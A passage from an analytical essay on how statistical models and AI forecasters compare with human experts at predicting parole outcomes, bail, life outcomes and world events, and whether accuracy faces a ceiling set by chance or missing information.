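Dawes gave equal weights to the test scores, grades and college selectivity of psychology students at the University of Oregon. The total had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, compared with 0.38 when the weights were fitted to outcomes. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19, though only 23 students had comparable ratings, so the low figure may be due to chance. Fitted weights partly reflect accidents of the sample, and Dawes says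 they need 15 or 20 cases per predictor before they do better than equal weights.

A study of Hodgkin's disease separates the two skills more clearly. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

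A formula that copies an expert can outperform that expert, as the "predicted judge" did in New York. Dawes reports that models of 26 of 29 clinical psychologists diagnosed patients better than the psychologists they copied. The one published exception he knew of involved 43 bank loan officers, who predicted bankruptcies with 74% accuracy, compared with 72% for their models. After another researcher rescaled the financial ratios, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they copied.

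These results weaken the premise's explanation that machines beat experts because they get feedback the experts lack. An equal-weight formula has learned from no outcomes. Someone only has to know which facts matter and whether each is a good or a bad sign. Much of the advantage over the experts therefore came from arithmetic, one of the few tasks that Grace lists as a clear case of machines passing the human range quickly.

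### In bail, the date belongs to the records

The timing of Kleinberg and colleagues' 2017 result in New York depended much more on data than on advances in AI. Logistic regression, a method decades older than the court records, could have achieved most of the gain. The researchers needed a very large set of cases with known outcomes, assigned to judges almost at random. If someone had collected similar records in 1980, a regression would probably have beaten the judges then.

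The date when machines passed the bottom of the human range is unknown, because no laypeople judged the New York cases. The Florida experiment did include laypeople, and COMPAS fell between a typical participant and the crowd of 20. The Illinois tally dates from 1928 and the Florida comparison from 2018, but the two studies measured different people on different outcomes. They therefore can't form a single timeline in which machines passed psychiatrists and, ninety years later, still hadn't clearly passed a crowd of laypeople.

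### Forecasting took about two years

On ForecastBench, the best model's overall score in July 2024 was almost the same as the public's median, and the superforecasters were 0.025 ahead of the public. If that gap is taken as the human range, the best model had crossed about a fifth of it by October 2025 and about a third by March 2026. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that models had likely matched the superforecasters.

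These figures are too imprecise to show that machines made two-thirds of the crossing in its last four months, although they imply it if read literally. The superforecasters' score alone has a standard error of about 0.010, or 40% of the width of the range, and the scoring method changed after 2024. At the rate of improvement that Bastani and colleagues estimated, 0.016 a year, machines would cross the whole range in about 19 months, which is close to the two years they seem to have taken.

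Several generations of models came out in those two years, so machines passed the human range quickly but in more than one step. The change was also gradual enough for people to predict. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people who extend trend lines had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

The two-year estimate depends on which people mark the bottom and top of the human range. ForecastBench scores each human group by its median forecast, so models had probably passed the typical untrained person before July 2024, and the crossing took longer than two years if it is measured from then. Good Judgment objects to the 2024 baseline, and if superforecasters have improved since, models may not have passed them yet. The tie with Metaculus's Pros makes a much later end date unlikely.

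The top of the human range in chess also rose over time. AI Impacts notes that the human record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because players learn from them. Rybka's rating of 2902 was above both Kasparov's best of 2851 and the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached eight years later, so the date when machines passed the human range is the same with either record.

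| | Machine reaches the bottom | Machine level with or ahead of experts | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole and reoffending | unknown | 1928, at predicting failure on parole | unknown |
| Bail | unknown | 2017, when researchers first had suitable records | unknown |
| World events | about July 2024 | about July 2026 | about 2 years |

Forecasting is the only one of these tasks with a known crossing time, and machines did not pass the human range in the "one step" the premise describes. The court cases are compatible with the premise but hardly test it, because the machine already matched or beat people in the first comparison. Even in forecasting, scarce feedback may do little to explain why the crossing was short. It took about as long as the crossing in ImageNet, where programs and people could check every answer immediately, and it happened while language models were improving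 quickly at most things. A fairer test would time the same models over the same years on a task with plenty of feedback.

### Scales and missing tests

The choice of measure can make the same progress look slow or sudden. In chess, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game. Suppose a program improves steadily by 43 points a year and always plays an average player, rated 1500. Its score would rise from 10% to 90% in about 18 years. Climbing from 2200, a professional's level, to Carlsen's record rating would take another 16 years but raise its score only from 98% to almost 100%. Someone who watched only these games would think the program had crossed the human range long before it reached the best players.

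Whether machines have passed the human range in forecasting can depend on what counts as the top of that range. If the top is the market price, machines haven't fully passed the range, since Dominus found that no human or machine entry on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market price.

The time a machine took to cross the human range depends just as much on where the bottom of the range is set. Alexander recalls on Slate Star Codex that he once used Go as an example of a sudden leap. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in an even game, and in March 2016 one beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. The crossing took six months if the range starts at professional level, but over 30 years if it starts at beginner level. In 1997 the best program had won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who gave it a head start of 11 stones.

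Long gaps between tests can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Metaculus's comparisons have a gap between mid-2025 and spring 2026, so a steady gain of about two points a month would look just as sudden there. The court studies are the extreme case because they have only one test.

### Why a machine might linger among humans

Alexander also suggested that machines might spend a long time inside the human range because people do some tasks with a brain built for others. He compared them to a child whose gaming computer is locked to run only Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of blocks inside the game. On this account, the worst chess players are almost as bad as possible, while masters have found a way to use far more of the brain's computing power. Alexander doubted that this was the full explanation, because driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains are built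 for, and in 2017 self-driving cars still seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

On this theory, a few people should be far better than their colleagues at weighing 21 facts about a parolee, since that is surely as unnatural as chess. The older studies don't show such prodigies. When three members of the Harvard dean's office and a formula each predicted the grades of 100 freshmen in 1936, all four had correlations in the 0.60s with the actual results, and the formula came second. A possible reason is that people who predict grades or parole, unlike chess masters, may never find out whether their methods work. Forecasting tournaments, which score predictions, have identified some exceptional forecasters, known as superforecasters.

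Alexander's third theory is that a machine's overall level is an average of its stronger and weaker skills. A self-driving car may have better reflexes than any person but cope worse with ice or animals on the road, which puts it somewhere within the human range. It could stay there for years while its weaker skills slowly improved.

The first ForecastBench results show a somewhat similar pattern. The best model nearly tied with the public in 2024 when its results were averaged across the benchmark's two halves, dataset questions and market questions. On dataset questions it was more than 40% of the way from the public to the superforecasters, but on market questions it was behind the public. Models seemed to start crossing the human range in July 2024, but they started earlier on dataset questions and later on market questions.

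Burgess's tally and the 1996 eye algorithm were also ahead of the experts in one respect and behind in another, but the theory isn't needed to explain these results, because such differences can come from where each side puts its cut-off. An algorithm that flags more patients than a doctor does will catch more disease and clear fewer healthy people, even if it ranks patients exactly as the doctor would. Likewise, a parole board that predicts failure only for the worst risks will be right more often when it predicts failure.

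Alexander found it surprising that an average of far better and far worse abilities should fall within the human range so often. One of his commenters suggested that people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance. The same selection could affect any list of how long machines took to pass the human range, since tasks on which they passed it at once, or before anyone thought of testing them, are the least likely to be recorded.

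## Whether a ceiling stops the machines

Once machines match the best people, they can keep improving only if something is left to predict. The argument's third premise is that very little is left, because part of every outcome is chance and the best people already predict most of the rest.

A wrong prediction can have several causes, but only chance sets a permanent limit on accuracy. Suppose a model rates a defendant as low-risk and he misses court. His bus may have broken down, which nobody could have foreseen. He may have had a night job, which the file didn't mention but better records would have. Or the file may have contained a telling combination of facts that the model had seen too rarely to learn from, in which case a better method or more cases might have helped.

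Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, express part of this as an equation. If *X* is the recorded facts about a person, *Y* the outcome and *f*(*X*) the prediction, then

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

The left side is the expected squared error. The first term on the right is how much outcomes vary among people with identical files, which Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error. The second is how far the prediction is from the true average for those people, which they call learning error. More cases or a better method can reduce only the learning error.

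"Irreducible" error here means error that can't be reduced with the given records. If a new fact distinguishes people whose files used to be identical, some of that error disappears. Irreducible error therefore combines chance with missing information, and the total doesn't show how much is chance.

### When 65% is a perfect score

Suppose half of defendants have a 35% true risk of reoffending and the other half have a 65% risk. A predictor who knows each defendant's risk should say "no" for the first half and "yes" for the second, and will be right 65% of the time. If she gives the risks themselves as her forecasts, her Brier score is 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.2275, compared with 0.25 for someone who gives the base rate of 50% for everyone.

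Her AUC is also 0.65. A random reoffender has a 65% chance of being in the high-risk half, and a random non-reoffender has a 65% chance of being in the low-risk half. She therefore correctly ranks 42.25% of pairs made up of one reoffender and one non-reoffender. In another 45.5% of pairs, both people are in the same half. These ties count as half, which brings the total to 65%.

Even a predictor that knew everything there is to know would get these low scores, so a low score doesn't prove that a method is weak. A predictor whose score has stopped rising may still be below the ceiling. Suppose the 65% and 35% were averages, and a further fact, such as whether the defendant has a job, splits each half in two. The high-risk half contains equal numbers of people with risks of 80% and 50%, and the low-risk half contains equal numbers with risks of 50% and 20%.

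| | Base rate only | Knows 35% or 65% | Also knows the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.725 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.250 | 0.2275 | 0.205 |

The new fact doubles the improvement in the Brier score, from 0.0225 to 0.045, and leaves accuracy at 65%. The predictor is now right for 80% of the defendants at the extremes but can only guess about the half who are at 50%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that 65% was the limit.

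### Two facts against 137

The accuracy of real predictions of reoffending seems to stop at about the same figure. Dressel and Farid found that a simple linear model using two facts, age and the total number of previous convictions, was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 137. Every method they tried reached about 65%. In Route Fifty's *Study* (2018), they took this as a hint, not proof, that much better predictions might be impossible. Dressel added that the recorded facts may not be good indicators of crime, in which case the limit would come from missing information rather than from chance.

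The result is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks. COMPAS uses relatively few of its 137 facts in its risk score, so the comparison hardly tests what the other facts could add. Lin and colleagues' regression later reached 68% accuracy on the same defendants. Accuracy can also stay the same when a model improves, as in the example above. When Lin and colleagues gave a model fuller descriptions of other defendants, its rankings improved but its accuracy barely changed.

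The history of risk tools doesn't settle the matter either. Burgess's pencil tally of 1928 can't be compared directly with recent pretrial tools, because the base rates and outcomes differ, but their results show no sign of a large improvement in ninety years.

The tools haven't changed much in that time, though. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discusses about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, including criminal risk. Most still rely on decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a few hand-picked facts. If courts have kept using the same kind of tool on the same kind of file, we would expect accuracy to stay steady with or without a ceiling.

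There is also direct evidence that people can know more than the file contains. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, about one judge in ten beat the risk tool, with the help of information outside the tool's data.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on a competition that tested prediction from very detailed records. In it, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for families in a long-running American study of children born around 2000 in 20 large cities. To predict one of these outcomes, a child's school grades at age 15, the teams had 12,942 facts collected between birth and age 9.

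The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple regression with four variables. For grades, the best model scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means predicting the average for every child and 1 means perfect prediction. Its squared error was 19% smaller than that from predicting the average, so its typical error was only 10% smaller. On the same scale, the predictor who knew every defendant's true risk would score 0.09, so 0.19 may not be far from the ceiling.

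Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. If weak methods were the problem, one might expect different methods to fail on different families, but they could have failed on the same ones because none of them had enough cases. The teams all learned about grades from the same 2,121 children, which is very few for so many facts. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 facts, a model that used each fact and each pair of facts would have 500,500 numbers to estimate.

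To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood, but after the last data were collected, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. His grades were low because he was attending online school that term from the basement, where he played video games. They recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

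Other surprises might have been avoidable. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbor got her ready for school when she was small, and the survey had no questions about neighbors. Hennessey had answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most distant of the four available answers. In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out.

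These stories show that chance and missing information both matter, but not how much each contributes. Almost any family can explain a child's grades afterwards. To learn whether a helpful neighbor predicts good grades, researchers would have to ask thousands of families about their neighbors, including families whose children did badly. The interviews also didn't reveal a short list of questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Adding many questions could make the predictions worse, because the number of possible combinations of answers grows much faster than the number of children.

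How much counts as chance also depends on when someone makes the prediction. When Bella was 9, nobody could have known that her father would die, but someone predicting her grades when she was 14 might have known about his death. Lundberg and colleagues expect life outcomes to remain hard to predict from surveys, except when the forecast covers a very short time or the same outcome in the past is a good guide. Reoffending may partly be such an exception, which would help explain why past convictions and age are such useful predictors.

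### A contest on parole records

In 2021, the US National Institute of Justice ran a contest to predict reoffending itself, with far more cases. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which covered more than 25,000 people released on parole in Georgia. Teams trained their models on about 18,000 of them and estimated the probability that each of the other 7,807 would be arrested for a new crime in the first year. They then did the same for the second and third years, leaving out anyone already arrested.

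The table gives the Brier scores for men, with teams from the contest's large-business category.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Same base rate for everyone | 0.215 | 0.188 | 0.164 |
| Best rule from age, race and sex | 0.210 | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| Fifth-placed team | 0.191 | 0.164 | 0.151 |
| Winning team | 0.190 | 0.154 | 0.146 |

Most of the winner's large improvement on 0.25 in the first year came from knowing that fewer than a third of the men were arrested. The winner's error was about 12% lower than the error from predicting the base rate for every man. The fifth-placed team was only 0.0014 behind, as one would expect if the leading teams had all extracted nearly all the useful information in the records.

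In the second year the winner removed 18% of the error. Teams had just received new facts about each person's supervision, such as how often officers had filed delinquency reports. These facts were averages over all three years of supervision, so a team predicting the second year could draw on reports from the second and third years, which no parole officer would have had at the time. This leak, rather than better records, may explain some or all of the extra gain.

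The National Institute of Justice attributes the winners' lead over the simple rules to both better techniques and additional data. The contest can't show how much each contributed, because the simple rules used no criminal history. A model like Dressel and Farid's, which uses age and past convictions, would have been a fairer comparison and might have closed much of the gap.

### Better records

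Even almost useless predictions may be only weak evidence that an outcome depends on chance. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* describes an attempt to use basic social and demographic facts to predict how long individuals would live. The best combination of algorithms scored 0.013 on the scale used for the children's grades, and most of its predictions were between 76 and 82 years. A doctor who knew that one of these people had advanced cancer could have predicted that person's lifespan much more accurately, so the low score mostly reflects information missing from the records.

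Language models can turn large amounts of text into data for a statistical model, which makes one kind of missing information easier to use. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, researchers used them to analyze essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The essays predicted cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. The researchers warn that the result may not apply to today's pupils. Measures drawn from written exchanges in a correctional facility have also helped to predict reoffending, but a language model's general knowledge of crime did not improve on predictions from the facts on record.

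So the gains have come from giving models new material. These gains are still too few to show how far the limit would move if courts gave models police reports or probation officers' notes. Lundberg and colleagues add that company and government data may cover far more people than surveys do but contain less useful information about each person.

### The case that forecasters are already near the limit

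People forecasting world events are not limited to a fixed file of information and can look up almost anything. Missing information is therefore less of a barrier, and the dispute is mainly about how much of the future depends on chance.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important limits on human ability, especially speed, matter in chess but in relatively few real jobs. (Narayanan also co-wrote the Fragile Families paper with many others.) They single out forecasting and persuasion as tasks with a lot of unavoidable error, where people already perform close to the limit. They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools.

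The essay doesn't measure how close people are to the limit. Its point about speed also fits forecasting poorly, if de Neufville is right that a bot can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. A forecaster who skips that research because the question isn't worth a week is limited by time rather than chance.

The prediction would also be hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor say they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, meaning probabilities that don't match how often things happen. And if the humans' "simple automated tools" come to include language models, the comparison will have AI on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have revised the prediction since, and haven't needed to, because a tie between machines and trained people is consistent with it.

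Daniel Reeves has a more quantitative argument for a nearby ceiling, which Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* In 2010, Reeves and his coauthors compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than the models' for football games and 6% smaller for film receipts. If markets full of motivated traders can barely improve on a simple formula, forecasts may have little room to become more accurate.

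Alexander replies that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams, which keeps games unpredictable. The 3% is also less trivial than it sounds. A model that used both teams' records beat one that used only which team was at home by 0.8 percentage points, and the market beat the records model by another 0.4, half the gain that came from adding the records. Reeves and his coauthors had anticipated the point about evenly matched teams and repeated the test on games between a winning team and a losing one. The markets' lead was still small.

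World events do seem more predictable than football. Alexander calculates that always saying 50% scores about 0.04 worse than the market on the games, but 0.13 worse than the Pros on Metaculus questions. However, part of that difference requires no insight. If only 20% of the questions resolved "yes", someone who said 20% every time would score 0.16, which is 0.09 better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Football offers no such easy gain, because each side wins about half the time.

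Alexander then estimates how well AI might eventually forecast. His scale puts the average person at 0, professional forecasters at 35 and perfect foresight at 100. AI would score 56 if its lead over the best people matched the markets' lead over the simple models, and 65 if it matched the lead that Samotsvety, a forecasting team, has over earlier top forecasters. He gets 85 by analogy with chess programs, which can now give top players a head start of more than two pawns.

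Each of these figures assumes that AI will gain as much as some earlier advance did, so none of them measures the ceiling. Alexander also says the underlying arithmetic is rough and relied partly on AI. The figures are more useful for showing what a plausible gain would look like. If the market gave an event a 50% chance and it was going to happen, forecasters at his three levels would on average say 54%, 56% and 62%. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%.

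He has also proposed a more direct test, in a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog. If people were close to a true limit in some skill, the best of them should be bunched together just below it. He argues that in mathematics the best person in a group keeps getting better as the group grows, up to Einstein, so only the number of people seems to limit the record. Another commenter answered that the great minds of the last two thousand years do look bunched, even though the population grew enormously.

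The test is inconclusive for forecasting. Samotsvety's record suggests that ordinary superforecasters aren't at the limit, but much of the evidence comes from the team's own website, and Alexander's estimates of its level range from 40 to 50 on his scale. Bunching would also be ambiguous. The leading teams in the parole contest were tightly bunched because they had the same records, and forecasters could be bunched because they read the same newspapers.

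### Data questions and trading profits

The best evidence that machines can outperform top humans comes from ForecastBench's dataset questions, on which 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that many systems probably outperform superforecasters on these questions. If so, the superforecasters had not reached the ceiling on accuracy for these questions.

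This is only a partial test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Some dataset questions are about political violence, but many are about prices, temperatures and other series. People may have done badly on the dataset questions mainly because they didn't download the data. A superforecaster might close the gap with a short program that calculated base rates, and the prediction allows people such tools.

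Trading profits suggest a larger advantage. At a prediction-market conference in 2026, a founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on events. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose. Both sell or develop forecasting systems and gain from such stories. Alexander believes them, but Astral Codex Ten gives no trading records.

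Luck is an unlikely explanation for the Kalshi profit. If every bet were fair, a trader's expected wealth would never change, so the chance of turning $35 into $2 million would be at most 35 in 2 million, or about one in 57,000. Kalshi may have enough users for someone to get that lucky, and only the winners give conference talks about it. But this founder's company, Preseen, also has a bot that came third in the Metaculus Cup, a result few other Kalshi users have.

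Even if the profits are real, they don't show that AI forecasts better than the best people. A trader only needs to be better than whoever set the price, which in a small market may be a few amateurs. Alexander points out that the best human forecasters probably make money too, but they need hours to find and analyze a mispriced market, whereas a bot can bet on hundreds a week. When he asked whether the founder could repeat the profits, the answer was no, because the AI had already taken the easy money and similar bots had begun to compete for the rest.

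### Two level seasons

Metaculus's bot team nearly tied with the Pros in both spring and summer 2026. After the large gain the year before, these results could look like the start of a plateau at the human level.

Two seasons can't show that. The bot team's score rose by one point between them, but Wilson's *p*-value for the change implies a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the true change could be anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 8. Metaculus's plain bots have been improving by about 0.9 points a month. If the bot team gained on the Pros at that rate, it would gain about 3.6 points in the four months between seasons. Both that gain and no gain at all are well within the range.

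A year would be more informative because, at 0.9 points a month, the bots would gain almost 11 points, or three times the standard error. Alexander likewise expects the answer to start becoming clear within a year and to be decisive within two.

A longer series of ties would still be ambiguous, because if the Pros use better AI every season, both sides could improve while the gap stays near zero. If new models stopped beating older ones on the same questions, with the same access to news, that would be a more reliable sign of a plateau. Metaculus can check this without human forecasters.

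### What a small gain is worth

Near a ceiling, improvements in the score look tiny. The predictor who knew every defendant's true risk improved the Brier score by only 0.0225, from 0.25 to 0.2275. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (Domingue, Rahal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that expresses such gains in money.

They replace each set of predictions with a weighted coin that is equally hard to predict. The coin's weight *w*, which is at least 0.5, is the solution to

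*w* ln *w* + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *w*) = the average logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome

If the older predictions correspond to a coin of weight *w*₀ and the better ones to a coin of weight *w*₁, the measure is (*w*₁ − *w*₀)/*w*₀. This is the expected profit per dollar from betting on the better coin at odds that are fair for the older one. In the example, quoting the base rate corresponds to a fair coin and knowing the true risks corresponds to a coin of weight 0.65, so the measure is 0.15/0.5, or 30 cents per dollar bet.

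Much smaller advantages can also add up. Suppose a bot can find events that a market prices at 50% but that happen 54% of the time. Its expected Brier score would be 0.0016 better than the market's, far too small a difference for ForecastBench to detect. If the bot followed the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible, it would stake 8% of its money on each such bet. Its money would typically double about every 216 bets and grow 57,000-fold in about 3,400.

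Over seven months, that is about 110 bets a week, so a small advantage on each bet could produce the profit reported on Kalshi. The actual advantage would have to be larger, because the calculation ignores fees and assumes that each bet settles before the next is placed. The market would also have to be big enough to accept stakes of $160,000 by the end.

*The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* (2026) says that forecasts consistently a few percent better than most people's are worth millions on prediction markets and billions on stock markets. These profits depend on forecasting better than other traders, so they would shrink as more people used equally good bots, even if everyone's forecasts kept improving.

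Bots can also be valuable without being more accurate than people. Alexander paid $8 for FutureSearch's forecast of whether a project would halve the rate of colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, so most people would never do it.

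A trader can profit from any difference between the forecast and the price, but outside markets the value of a small gain in accuracy depends on how close the estimate is to the threshold for the decision. A judge who releases everyone with a risk below 40% will release a defendant whether the estimate is 20% or 24%, but will jail the defendant if a correction raises the estimate from 38% to 42%.
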